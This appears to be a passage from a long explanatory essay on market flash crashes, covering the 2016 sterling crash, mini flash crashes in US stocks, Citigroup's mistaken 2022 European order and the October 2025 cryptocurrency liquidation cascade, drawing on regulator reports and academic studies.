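The SEC's staff drew no conclusion about the cause and recommended no policy, but the rules still changed. Since 2017, all other venues have had to wait for the listing exchange to reopen a paused share before they resume trading it. If the orders at the reopening are too one-sided, the exchange waits longer and allows a wider range of prices. In 2019 the SEC made the price bands permanent and approved ending the practice of doubling their width at the opening.

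The bands have a mixed record. At first they halted less heavily traded securities more often than the simpler pauses they replaced, and they did not reduce the number of erroneous trades that exchanges had to cancel. The separate market-wide pause worked as intended on four days in March 2020. Some of the later trouble came from defects in the exchanges' own systems. In January 2023 an error with a backup system caused the New York Stock Exchange to skip its opening auction in many shares, and it later cancelled thousands of trades. In June 2024 a fault in the published bands let shares in Berkshire Hathaway, worth over $600,000 each, trade at about $185.

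### Forty seconds in sterling

Currencies have no central exchange. Banks and other dealers trade them with customers and with one another, either directly or on electronic platforms. Shortly after midnight London time on 7 October 2016, the pound fell about 9% against the dollar.

The official inquiry, BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), by a working group led by officials from the Bank of England and the BIS, divides the event into phases. For the first few seconds the market was under pressure but orderly. According to the extracts in Pound Sterling Live's *Flash crash of the Pound*, the pound fell from $1.2600 to $1.2494 between 00:07:03 and 00:07:11 as traders exchanged £252 million on the Reuters platform, nearly all of it sold by eager sellers. Spreads stayed close to normal until 00:07:14. In the second phase the pound plunged, rebounded and swung widely for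 several minutes, with lower volume and fewer firms trading. Liquidity took hours to recover fully.

*The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018) estimated, from the exchange rate's past behaviour, that the sell orders on the Reuters platform should have moved it by between 1.03% and 2.87%. The fall of 1.8% in the first 15 seconds is well within that range, so it is consistent with someone selling a large amount, but the full 9% fall is far outside it. If the estimates are used for the first fall *d*, the feedback gain needed to reach 9% is between 0.68 and 0.89. The true gain may have been higher, because the sell orders counted in the paper include some that the fall itself triggered.

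The BIS group put considerable weight on the time of day, when London traders had gone home and Asian traders were just starting work. According to a summary quoted by the blog Trading Game, the staff on duty had less experience of sterling, lower risk limits and less knowledge of which algorithms suited the conditions. That last point comes close to describing poor instructions, though the group gave no example.

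Option hedging added to the selling. In an invented example, a bank has sold a customer the right to sell it £100 million at $1.20. With the pound at $1.26, the customer will probably never use this right, and the bank might protect itself by selling £20 million. If the pound drops to $1.22, a payout becomes more likely, and the bank might need to have sold £40 million in total, so it sells another £20 million into a falling market. Portfolio insurance worked the same way in 1987. A bank that didn't hedge could face a ruinous loss. Stop orders probably contributed to the selling as well.

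### When the futures price disappears

The selling also appears to have set off an automatic pause in sterling futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. This pause may have deepened sterling's fall, although a five-second pause on the same exchange in 2010 may have helped to end that year's fall. Currency dealers kept trading during the 2016 pause, and many of their programs used the futures price to decide what to quote. Once that price stopped updating, a program could keep quoting without it, quote much more cautiously, or withdraw. The BIS group thought that the pause, together with a shortage of orders on the main currency platform, led more firms to withdraw.

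The timing fits, since the Reuters order book had almost no buyers from about 00:07:17. But Noss and colleagues say it is difficult to know how much weight to give the pause. Their work is not fully independent of the BIS group's, because Crowley-Reidy also helped lead that inquiry.

On 28 November 2025 the cooling failed at a data centre near Chicago, and the exchange's owner, CME Group, had to stop trading for about 11 hours, according to Reuters' *Currency trading costs jumped during November's CME outage, SNB report says*. This was a cleaner test of what happens when the futures price disappears, because no crash was in progress. *How resilient are decentralised markets?*, a study for the Swiss National Bank by Barthe, Frei and Maag (2026), found that currency trading continued through banks and smaller platforms, but at a much higher cost.

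Euro-dollar spreads widened up to eightfold during the CME outage, and those of non-bank trading firms widened nearly thirtyfold, according to FX Markets' *CME outage exposed FX market's futures dependency, says SNB*. At least one such firm stopped quoting altogether, according to *CME futures outage caused FX spot pricing problems*. This supports the BIS group's explanation, because it shows that losing the futures price is enough to make market makers retreat even on a quiet day. The comparison is imperfect because the outage also shut down EBS, one of the main platforms for trading currencies directly, and lasted far longer than the 2016 pause.

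Trading records from 2016 also show dealers retreating. *Flash Crash in an OTC Market* (Schroeder, Allan and colleagues, 2018) uses reports that firms must file with Britain's FCA on their currency derivatives, mostly agreements to exchange pounds and dollars at a later date. Normally, 61% of these trades were between dealers, who use them to pass on the risks they take from customers. During the crash that share fell to 2%. Dealers could offset only 31% of their customer trades, and their own trading dropped to less than 1% of its usual level. The cost of buying and then selling again rose about sixtyfold.

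Hedge funds, asset managers and other financial firms stepped in to buy at low prices. Schroeder and colleagues also found that poor liquidity in either the derivatives market or the ordinary currency market tended to worsen liquidity in the other, as dealers in one market took their prices from the other. Both markets were reacting to the same plunge, so it is hard to be sure how much of this was feedback between them.

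One firm probably could not have prevented the crash with a better program. A dealer that did not rely on futures prices might have kept quoting, but it would have faced nearly all the selling alone, with almost nobody to pass the risk on to, so its owner would probably have preferred a program that stopped quoting.

### Mistakes the inquiries may have missed

A sceptic could object that official inquiries find interaction effects because firms do not volunteer their errors. A bank that admits to a bad order risks fines, lawsuits and losing customers. Knight's mistake became public because it nearly destroyed the firm. Investigators might never learn of an error that cost a large bank a few million dollars, and would be left to describe a "confluence of factors".

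The sterling crash is the best case for blaming incompetence. The Irish Times' *Citi trader exacerbated October sterling 'flash crash'*, a report from the Financial Times, says that a British investigation focused on Citigroup's trading desk in Tokyo. According to people involved, one of the bank's traders sent repeated sell orders as the pound fell, and one source said the trader had "panicked". Finance Magnates' *Citi Asian Desk Participated in British Pound Flash Crash* adds that the trader used an aggregator, a program that sends orders to several trading venues at once. Citi replied that it had managed the situation appropriately and that its systems and controls had worked throughout.

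BusinessLIVE's *Report on sterling flash crash is out* (2017) notes that the BIS group avoided discussing the conduct of individual banks or traders, so the group could not have settled the matter. It found little hard evidence of a typing error or market abuse but could not rule out either. Its description of the second phase is consistent with the Citi story, since it suggests that individual firms' actions mattered more once few firms were still trading. Noss and colleagues had data from a platform that handled only 5–10% of trading between the pound and the dollar, so they could easily have missed a mistake made elsewhere.

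The objection is weaker for Treasuries. Staff at the five agencies could see which firms had placed which orders, so a large mistaken purchase should have appeared as an unusual trade or a sudden change in a firm's holdings. But their data left out banks' trades with their own customers, interest-rate swaps and options, and a firm that made a mistake in one of those markets might have hedged it with many ordinary-looking futures trades. A hidden mistake would explain less of what happened in August 2015, because prices had been falling around the world before the market opened.

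Sinclair (2019), in *Anatomy of flash events*, observed that currency platforms carry a significant number of quotes each week that are wrong by one "big figure", typically a whole cent, and that these errors rarely affect the market. An undisclosed error could therefore have triggered any of the three events without explaining how far prices moved. The banks that hedged options and the dealers that withdrew would have done the same if a deliberate sale had started the move.

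The Citi allegation is different because it concerns what made the crash worse. The people who described the orders thought Citi had helped push the pound from $1.26 to its low of $1.14, but did not think it had started the fall. With almost no buyers left, even modest orders could have moved the price a long way. If the account is right, a price limit in Citi's software might have made the crash noticeably shallower, though the pound would still have fallen.

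## Crashes of single stocks that last seconds

Because explaining a single large crash requires so much judgement, some researchers have studied *mini flash crashes*, sharp price moves in one stock that are over within seconds. These have happened thousands of times, so researchers can measure how often one order causes most of the price move, whether they become more common as trading speeds up, and what high-frequency traders usually do during them.

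Under the usual definition, from the data company Nanex, the price must change by more than 0.8% in one direction, over more than ten trades (some studies accept exactly ten), within 1.5 seconds. Rises count as well as falls and are about as common. On 7 October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell by $1.89, or 1.6%, in under 400 milliseconds and then returned to their earlier price (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012, *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*).

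The definition does not require the price to recover, and many of these moves persist. In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found that about a quarter of the events in 2007 and 2008 had almost fully reversed after a single trade, but about 30% had recovered less than a fifth of the move even after 50 trades.

*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) counted 18,520 events in US stocks between 2006 and 2011, roughly a dozen per trading day. Similar events happen on exchanges in other countries, including Austria (Mestel, Steffen and Theissen, 2024).

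### Orders that sweep through one exchange

Golub and colleagues blame these crashes on a gap in US trading rules. An exchange may not fill an order at a price worse than the best one displayed elsewhere, but this rule protects only the best price on each exchange, not the orders at worse prices.

Suppose exchanges A and B each show a bid for 100 shares at $10.00. A's next bids are for 200 shares at $9.95 and 800 at $9.85, and B's next bid is for 2,000 at $9.99. A trader with 1,200 shares to sell can send 100 to B, which uses up B's protected bid, and 1,100 to A. The last 800 shares sell at $9.85, so the price on A falls 1.5%, even though B's next bidder would have paid $9.99.

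When traders mark an order as an *intermarket sweep order*, they take responsibility for respecting the protected prices on other exchanges, so the exchange that receives it can fill it without checking those prices. Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 mini flash crashes from four very volatile months in 2008 and 2010. They classed 68% as the result of sweep orders. In another 5%, an exchange had passed part of an ordinary order to its rivals and filled the rest itself, with the same effect. The remaining 27.5% fitted neither pattern.

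Sweeping one exchange looks like a poor instruction because it costs the sender money. The average event involved about 14,350 shares and a price change of 2.45%. If one seller sold all those shares in a $50 stock, spread evenly over the fall, the seller would receive about $8,800 less than at the starting price. A program that used deeper levels of the other exchanges' order books could often get a better price.

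But the orders on those other exchanges may be gone by the time the seller's order arrives. In 38% of the events, nobody traded at the best displayed price, apparently because the trader who posted it had already cancelled. A trader who expects this may prefer to sell quickly on one exchange and accept a worse price. Golub and colleagues suspect that high-frequency traders sent most of the sweep orders, since ordinary investors cannot send them directly. They acknowledge that this is speculation, and brokers can also send such orders.

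### Programs that crowd into the same trade

Johnson and colleagues think the cause is competition among programs that trade faster than people can react. Their main evidence is a change in the pattern of price-move sizes. Among events that lasted more than a second, larger moves were rarer, and their frequency fell with size in the regular way common in financial markets. This pattern broke down when the researchers added shorter events. For crashes, the change began at about 650 milliseconds, roughly how long a chess grandmaster needs to notice that her king is in checkmate. The researchers concluded that machines alone set the price below this limit.

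One model proposed to explain why machines would produce more extreme moves has *N* traders. Each trader looks at whether the price rose or fell in each of the last *m* steps and uses whichever of its strategies has worked best recently. The model has 2^(*m*+1) different strategies. A very fast program has time to consider only a short history, so *m* is small and there are few strategies to choose from. Many programs then use the same one and trade in the same direction at once.

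With 1,000 traders, the model gives these results:

| Steps of history, *m* | Different strategies | Typical price move, in the model's units |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 16,384 | 31 |
| 3 | 16 | 144–204 |

When strategies are plentiful, traders' orders mostly cancel out, so the typical price move grows with the square root of the number of traders, *N*, rather than in proportion to *N* as it does when traders crowd into the same strategies. In a University of Miami press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson calls such a crowd a "cyber mob".

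This would be an interaction effect, because each program is following its own best strategy. Improving one program would not help much. In the model, more varied strategies make extreme moves smaller. Adding traders with random strategies shrinks these moves by up to about 30%, and adding traders who oppose the most popular strategies shrinks them to about a tenth of their size.

Speed alone does not show that programs were reacting to one another, because one large order, possibly sent by a person, can also use up twenty waiting bids in a few milliseconds. Johnson and colleagues also doubted that a trading rule was to blame, because rises were as common as falls and a rule such as a limit on short selling affects only falls. But the rule that Golub and colleagues blame works the same way in both directions, so this reasoning does not rule it out. Johnson and colleagues accept that choosing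 between explanations may require data on who made each trade.

### One large order or many small ones

Braun and colleagues looked for signs that a single large order had caused a crash. Such an order should make the best bid drop in one big jump, whereas many small orders should make it drop in a series of small steps.

Braun and colleagues found 5,529 events among S&P 500 stocks in 2007 and 2008, using a two-second limit because their data recorded times only to the second. In 57% of the crashes and 60% of the upward spikes, one jump moved the best price by at least 0.5%. In 40% of crashes and 45% of spikes, the jump met the 0.8% threshold by itself. They concluded that most mini flash crashes do not need feedback among high-frequency traders.

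An event that consists of one order has a feedback gain near zero, because the first fall is the whole fall. But the size of the fall depends on how many other orders are waiting. Goldman Sachs shares had 124 events in 2008, while Apple shares had nine. Braun and colleagues compared typical order books for the two stocks. Apple's had orders at nearly every price, while Goldman's had many empty price levels, so a large order could make the price fall further.

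The test has gaps. The best bid can also jump because a trader cancels it, with no large order involved, and a program may send a large order in response to other programs' recent actions. Some events also came in groups. On 10 December 2008, shares in six energy companies crashed within the same second. One order in one stock cannot explain that, but a trader selling a basket of energy shares could.

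### Gaps in the order book in 2014 and 2021

*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) repeated this work with newer and more precise data. It covered 100 frequently traded US stocks in 2014 and 100 in 2021, including trading before and after normal hours. The last two rows of the table are calculated from its counts.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Mini flash crashes and spikes | 526 | 1,461 |
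| On the busiest day | 33 | 492 |
| On all other days | 493 | 969 |
| Trading days per event for an average stock, without the busiest day | 51 | 26 |

The busiest day of 2021 was 28 January, when 444 of the 492 events were in American Airlines. Henrichs and colleagues attribute the surge to a *short squeeze*. Investors who had borrowed and sold shares, hoping to buy them back more cheaply, rushed to buy as prices rose, which pushed prices up further.

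In both years, a single jump in the best price again made up much of the price move in many events. The largest jumps tended to follow very little trading, so the orders that caused them were probably large only relative to the orders waiting to be filled. The average spread also widened before the events began. Many events happened just after the market opened at 9:30 or after it closed at 4:00, when few orders are waiting.

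From this, Henrichs and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a momentary gap in the queue of orders. Traders cancel some of the orders near the current price, and the next market order trades at a price beyond the gap. They argue that it does not matter whether the traders involved are high-frequency traders, since anyone can cancel or send an order. They add that the pattern looked much the same in 2007–2008, 2014 and 2021, although the mix of traders had changed.

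The widening spreads and small trading volumes are good evidence for the gaps. The evidence on who makes them is much weaker, because the data did not identify traders or include the full order book. Henrichs and colleagues inferred the cancellations rather than observed them. If market makers' programs all cancel in response to the same signal, the gap is itself an interaction effect, even when a single order then moves the price across it.

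The rise from 526 events to 1,461 is weak evidence on whether better technology makes mini flash crashes more common. One stock on one day accounts for 30% of the 2021 total. Only 81 stocks appear in both samples, and the 2021 sample includes newcomers such as Tesla and Moderna. A fixed threshold of 0.8% also picks up more events in a year when prices move more, and the counts are not adjusted for how much trading took place.

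The figures are evidence against the idea that better trading technology alone would eliminate these events. Even excluding the busiest day of each year, the number of events roughly doubled over seven years. Price bands of 5% or more are also unlikely to prevent most moves of about 1%.

Another possible explanation is news. *Cross-Section of Mini Flash Crashes and Their Detection by a State-Space Approach* reports that these events are more frequent around major announcements and suggests that markets are simply absorbing information faster. That could explain many of the price moves that last, but it doesn't explain well why a price would drop and then return to its starting level one trade later.

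### What high-frequency traders do during sharp moves

To find out who supplies liquidity in these moments, researchers need data that identify the type of trader. In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) used Nasdaq records that separate 26 high-frequency trading firms from everyone else. Sokolov, one of the researchers, gives the details in a version included in his thesis, *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (2017).

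They divided 2008 and 2009 into ten-second intervals for 40 large stocks and picked out the 0.1% with the most extreme price changes, about 45,200 intervals. The average price change in these was 0.48%, so most were smaller than a mini flash crash. For each interval, they took the number of shares that high-frequency traders traded in the direction of the price move and subtracted the number those firms traded against it. A negative result means that the firms dampened the move.

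| Type of extreme move | High-frequency traders' net trading with the move, in shares per stock |
|---|---|
| All | −243 |
| Smallest quarter | −116 |
| Largest quarter | −546 |
| One stock moving alone | −1,296 |
| Two or more stocks moving at once | +549 |

On average, the firms traded against the extreme moves, and did so most during the largest ones. There was little sign that they caused the moves, since heavier net trading by the firms in one interval did not make an extreme move more likely in the next. But when three or more stocks moved sharply together, the firms traded in the direction of the moves and added to the pressure on prices.

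Brogaard and colleagues think risk limits explain the switch. A firm can buy one falling stock and wait for it to recover, but doing the same with ten at once adds up to a much larger bet on the whole market. By a rough estimate, the amount these firms could lose over the next ten seconds, if those seconds went unusually badly, rose from $936 when one stock was moving to over $5,000 when more than ten were. Many firms may reach their limits at the same time, as Aldrich and colleagues suspect arbitrageurs did in 2010.

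Another team got a different answer from Nasdaq data for 2008 to 2010, though its view changed between drafts. In July 2019, a draft by Desagre, Laly and colleagues, *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events*, credited high-frequency traders with "virtuous behavior" during crashes. By December, Desagre and colleagues had concluded that these traders significantly worsened moves of 1.5 seconds. The published study, *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events* by Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), finds no evidence that high-frequency traders start the moves but finds that they make them worse.

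Part of the difference may come from how the researchers define an event. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean follow the sequence of price changes to find exactly when each crash starts and ends, instead of using fixed intervals. Suppose high-frequency traders sell 1,000 shares during a half-second crash and buy 1,200 over the next nine seconds. Over a ten-second interval, they would appear to have steadied the price by buying a net 200 shares, even though their selling during the crash made it worse.

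This cannot be the whole explanation, because Brogaard and colleagues got similar results with one-second intervals. But even a second is long for these programs, and the researchers could not rule out that the firms added to the price moves in the first few milliseconds. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean warn regulators against hasty conclusions because the choice of method is critical.

British data show more of what happened because they include cancelled orders. *How do participants behave during Flash events?* (Aquilina, Eyles and colleagues, 2018), a study for the Financial Conduct Authority, examined 40 sharp moves in UK stocks between January 2014 and June 2015. All exceeded 1% and at least half reversed within 30 minutes, though some took several minutes to reach their peak or low.

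Large banks and similar firms did most of the buying or selling that drove prices. High-frequency traders at first traded against the moves, then joined in on a smaller scale. In moves that took less than a second, they cancelled their best-priced orders and put them back only after the pressure eased. In longer moves, they shifted orders further from the current price. Aquilina and colleagues think this probably made the moves larger, even though the traders never left the market completely.

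The study cannot show how often a single order causes a crash, because it left out moves that affected only one trading venue. It also could not separate the banks' own trading from their customers' orders, so some of the selling may have come from investors' stop orders.

### How much one firm's software could prevent

These studies reach different conclusions partly because they cover different parts of the same event. A crash can require both a large order and a gap in the order book.

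The firm that sends the order has the clearest reason to improve its software. A program that checks how many orders are waiting, or sets a tighter price limit, saves its owner money and prevents some crashes even if no other firm changes anything. If Braun and colleagues are right about the jumps, such changes could matter in more than half of all cases. More capable software would therefore help more against mini flash crashes than against large ones, although the 2021 counts show no sign that such improvements had made mini flash crashes rare.

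Market makers have much less reason to change. In the British sample, high-frequency traders made an average profit of about £2,200 per event, and typically about £100, while the banks lost money. Cancelling orders quickly helped protect the high-frequency traders. A more capable program, meaning one that serves its owner better, might cancel even sooner and leave a wider gap.

A market-wide crash also differs from many mini flash crashes added together. High-frequency traders steadied single stocks, but in the same data they did the opposite when several stocks moved at once. Evidence from thousands of small events may therefore make these firms look more dependable than they would be in a crash like that of 2010.

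## Citigroup's mistaken order, 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The order covered hundreds of stocks in 13 European countries, whereas many mini flash crashes seem to start with one large order in one stock. The firm's controls blocked most of the order, but an execution algorithm still sold $1.4 billion in about 14 minutes, while share indices across the continent fell and recovered.

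Two British regulators investigated and fined the firm. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) concentrates on the incident. The Prudential Regulation Authority is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, and its *Final Notice* (2024) also covers the four years before the incident. All times are London time.

### A number in the wrong box

That morning a client wanted to sell futures on the MSCI World, an index of shares from many countries. The trade would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices, so a trader set out to offset part of the risk by selling European shares. It was a public holiday in Britain, and the trader was working from home, according to Bloomberg Law's *The 15 Minutes on the Citi Trading Desk Behind Flash Crash* (2024).

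The tool that traders often used to build such a basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader used the order-entry system, PTE, directly. PTE had one box for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the second box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order was more than 7,600 times too large.

A coincidence then hid the mistake. The trader checked the order's size in a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index's last closing price. The data feed for that price was down, so PTE used −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the $58 million the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total, but the trader did not check them.

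The order was a poor instruction, because Citigroup's programs sold what the trader had told them to sell. Using −1 for a missing price was closer to a defect, because nobody would want a missing price to produce a believable total.

### 711 warnings in one window

PTE had two kinds of limit. A *hard block* cancelled an order, and the trader could not override it. A *soft block* produced a warning that the trader could dismiss. At 8:56 a window opened with 711 warnings of both kinds, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed all the soft blocks at once without reading the rest.

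One of the hidden warnings concerned the basket's total value, which was far above a soft limit of $100 million. That warning would not have helped much, because the missing data meant it showed only that the total "cannot be found". A second window showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
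| Orders that hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248 billion |
| Orders that the trading system rejected on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Orders that reached the execution algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Orders that other controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares sold before the cancellation | 283 | $1.4 billion |

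The hard blocks applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares, and London had none for the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had had a basket-level block since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by 2022. The FCA concluded that the same control in London would have cancelled the entire order. A block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume would also have cancelled it, but Citigroup applied that block only to orders that bypassed its algorithms. Knight Capital also had automatic shut-offs in one part of the firm but not in the part that needed them.

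The trader was careless, but people tend to dismiss warnings that appear often and rarely matter. In November 2020, another incident on the same desk began when a trader closed a PTE warning about price limits. The trader explained that it came up frequently. Three months earlier, internal auditors had reported that nobody was checking whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks, and that mistaken orders might "potentially cause market disruption".

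### Fourteen minutes of selling

The execution algorithm was designed to get close to the day's *volume-weighted average price*, the average price of all shares traded that day. It split each order across the rest of the day according to the usual trading volume in each hour. The FCA found that it worked as Citigroup expected. Because the order was so large, the algorithm sold about $100 million a minute, so every 35 seconds it sold as much as the trader had meant to sell in total.

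In 2010 the mutual fund company chose an unwise selling rule, whereas Citigroup's trader entered the wrong quantity into an algorithm with a sensible one. This difference affects the feedback gain. In 2010 the algorithm's own sales may have raised the day's trading volume and made it sell faster, but Citigroup's algorithm followed past volume, so its sales could not speed it up in this way.

Other automatic controls suspended most of the orders after selling began. One control stopped the sale of a stock if its price moved 15% from its level when the order arrived, but it suspended only eight orders. Citigroup had raised that limit from 5% during the turbulence of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the total sale would have been significantly smaller under the old limit.

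Citigroup's monitoring staff were slow to notice the mistake. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not pass them on. While prices fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and searched the news for an explanation. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

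The trader found the mistake at 9:07, when a check of the desk's overall risk showed a fast-growing $800 million bet against European shares instead of the expected bet on rising prices. It took the trader several attempts to cancel the orders, which finally worked at 9:10:30.

### The fall in Stockholm and elsewhere

Nordic markets fell furthest. The main indices dropped by about 8% in Sweden, 7% in Finland and 6.5% in Denmark, according to a disciplinary decision summarised in Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*. Belgium's index fell by over 5% and the French and Dutch indices by about 3%, as Mellor (2022) reported in *One Citi trader's bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash*. An index of continental European shares was just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

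Nasdaq, which runs the Nordic exchanges, found that prices had returned to near their earlier levels within about seven minutes. Sweden's index ended the day 1.9% lower, according to Global Trading's *Citigroup blames fat finger for European market crash*, so the lasting loss was ordinary.

Neither British regulator explained why Nordic shares fell most. One possible reason is that the hard blocks protected the largest companies. The blocks cancelled 58 orders averaging over $4 billion each, while the remaining 291 averaged less than $0.7 billion. The basket followed an index that gives bigger companies more weight, and the Nordic countries have fewer very large listed companies than France or Switzerland. More of the Nordic orders may therefore have got through.

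The holiday made this worse. With London closed, European stock markets had about a quarter less liquidity than normal, according to Bloomberg's *Citi's Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*. A sale that would lower prices by 1% on a normal day, before anyone reacts, would lower them by 1.33% with that much less liquidity, and the feedback gain would also rise by a third.

| Gain on a normal day | Total fall on a normal day | Gain on the holiday | Total fall on the holiday |
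|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 1.4% | 0.4 | 2.2% |
| 0.6 | 2.5% | 0.8 | 6.7% |

The gains in the table are invented, but they show that a holiday deepens a price fall much more when traders already react strongly to falling prices. If nobody had reacted, the holiday would have made the fall only a third deeper.

### How much of the fall came from the order

It is unknown how much of the fall came from Citigroup's selling and how much from other traders' responses. The FCA wrote only that the sales "coincided" with the drop. Nasdaq identified Citigroup as the largest seller and the firm that triggered the event, but that does not show what other traders did.

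Sales of $1.4 billion briefly wiped about $315 billion off the value of European shares, but the gap between these amounts does not prove that feedback amplified the fall. When one share trades at a lower price, every other share in that company is valued lower too, so even a fall without feedback destroys far more value on paper than anyone sells.

Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula, applied earlier to the 2010 crash, also gives a rough estimate of how far Citigroup's selling alone would have pushed down Nordic share prices. Bloomberg reports that €378 million of shares traded in the Nordic markets between 8:57 and 9:05, about five times the average. The extra €300 million or so was about 6% of a normal day's volume. If it was all Citigroup's selling, and a typical daily price move was 2%, the formula predicts a fall of about 1.4%. Turning that into a 7% fall would take a gain of 0.8.

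I would not rely heavily on this number, because Citigroup's actual share of the trading could be quite different. The speed of the selling might explain the gap, as it might for the 2010 crash.

The timing is slightly better evidence that other traders' responses mattered. Nordic prices had recovered by about 9:05, but Citigroup was still selling shares until 9:10:30. If the $800 million position the trader noticed at 9:07 consisted of the mistaken sales, Citigroup sold another $600 million in the next three and a half minutes. As in 2010, heavy selling continued while prices stayed up. However, Citigroup's controls might have suspended most of the Nordic orders by then, in which case prices there recovered because the selling stopped.

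Some people quickly blamed other programs. John Plassard of the Swiss bank Mirabaud told Bloomberg that the problem was not the mistake itself but "all the algorithms and stops that were triggered". He also complained about the influence of *commodity trading advisors*, funds that often use programs to follow price trends. Transtrend, one such fund manager, replied that it had sold no shares during the crash and "only bought", according to HedgeNordic (2022), though this is little evidence of what other funds did. Plassard's explanation is plausible, because stop orders would have triggered automatically in a fall of this size, but he gave no figures for how much they sold.

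### The fines and the new limits

The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. BaFin, the German regulator, imposed a further €13 million fine (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024), and Nasdaq's Stockholm and Helsinki exchanges imposed smaller ones. Citigroup had already lost $48 million on the trades, which Nasdaq declined to cancel. Unlike Knight's penalty, the British fines alone were larger than the trading loss.

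Citigroup made the most important repairs within 11 days. It added hard blocks for the London desk at $4 billion for a whole basket and at 95% of a stock's daily volume. It also lowered the hard limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price limit from 15% to its earlier 5%. In July 2022 the Prudential Regulation Authority required an independent review, which found that Citigroup had tested each system separately without following an order through all of them. An end-to-end test might have shown what happened to an extremely large basket.

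Citigroup already had the technology to do all of this. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised the firm's controls since 2018, and in August 2020 it wrote to trading firms about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades.

### A hard limit or a sturdier market

There was no reason other than the mistake for European shares to drop 4% that morning. The case for a hard limit on the whole basket is strong because it would have caught the mistake even though the trader ignored every warning. The Helsinki exchange's disciplinary committee expected the firm's controls to stop the slip because it considered such slips "quite easily recurring".

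A $4 billion limit would still have let through an order 69 times larger than the trader intended, but the same algorithm would have spread that order over the rest of the day at about $9 million a minute, less than a tenth of the actual pace. This would have left much more time to notice the mistake and find buyers.

Still, limits work only if every firm has them and they stay switched on. In May 2021 another Citigroup system sent an exchange more than a million orders for one stock, at about 600 a second. A software bug had disabled the control against duplicate orders four months earlier, and the exchange noticed the problem before Citigroup did. A firm might also have a real reason to sell $1.4 billion of shares in a quarter of an hour, such as escaping a losing position. That order would pass the new basket limit, and prices might fall just as far.

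I think the critics are right that the market remained fragile, although a hard limit would have prevented this crash. They usually propose a better circuit breaker. Nasdaq Stockholm already halted individual shares after large moves, with a different threshold for each, but these halts did not keep the index from falling 8%. Europe also mostly set such rules country by country, while Citigroup's order hit 13 countries at once.

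A month later, Verena Ross, chair of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, said the design of circuit breakers might need discussion (Euronews, 2022). ESMA later set out what it expected of exchanges' circuit breakers. PwC's *ESMA puts forward expectations towards effective circuit breaker implementation* lists the May 2022 crash among the reasons.

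## Forced selling in cryptocurrency markets, October 2025

In the 24 hours beginning on 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency exchanges closed more than $19 billion of their customers' positions. The exchanges were following their published rules, whereas the Citigroup crash started with one trader's typing error. Under those rules, an exchange automatically sells a borrower's holdings once losses have used up most of the collateral, and each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. Such a cascade can happen without a faulty program, although Binance, the largest exchange, did have faults that day.

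### From a losing bet to a forced sale

Most trading in cryptocurrency derivatives uses *perpetual futures*, contracts that follow a coin's price but never expire. Traders who bet on a rise are *long* and those who bet on a fall are *short*. When the contract costs more than the coin, the longs pay the shorts a regular fee, which pulls the two prices back together. In *Autodeleveraging*, Chitra (2026) puts trading in these contracts on the large centralised exchanges at nearly $58.5 trillion in 2024, over three times those exchanges' trading in the coins themselves. The contracts attract traders partly because they require little money upfront. Some exchanges allow a position 125 times as large as the *margin*, the collateral behind it, compared with about 10 to 15 times for index futures in Chicago.

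Suppose a coin trades at $100, and Ana puts up $1,000 in margin to buy 100 contracts worth $10,000 in total. A fall to $90 would wipe out her margin, so the exchange sells her contracts once the price falls to $91, while she still has $100 left. This is called *forced liquidation*. The exchange sells to whoever is bidding, which in this thin market means 50 contracts at $90.50 and 50 at $90, so Ana loses $975.

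Ben went long 100 contracts at $99 with a margin of $990. Ana's liquidation has pushed the price below his threshold of $90.09, which triggers his liquidation too. His contracts sell to the remaining bids, 50 at $89 and 50 at $88. He loses $1,050, which is $60 more than he put up, and the lower price could trigger the liquidation of anyone with a threshold above $88.

The exchange's insurance fund normally covers the missing $60. If the fund runs out, the exchange uses *auto-deleveraging*, which closes profitable traders' positions. Suppose Carla went short 100 contracts at $100. The exchange closes Ben's contracts against hers at $89.10, the price at which his margin reaches zero, instead of selling them to the last bidders. Carla keeps a profit of $1,090 but gains nothing from any further fall. No sell order reaches the order book, so the price stays at $90.

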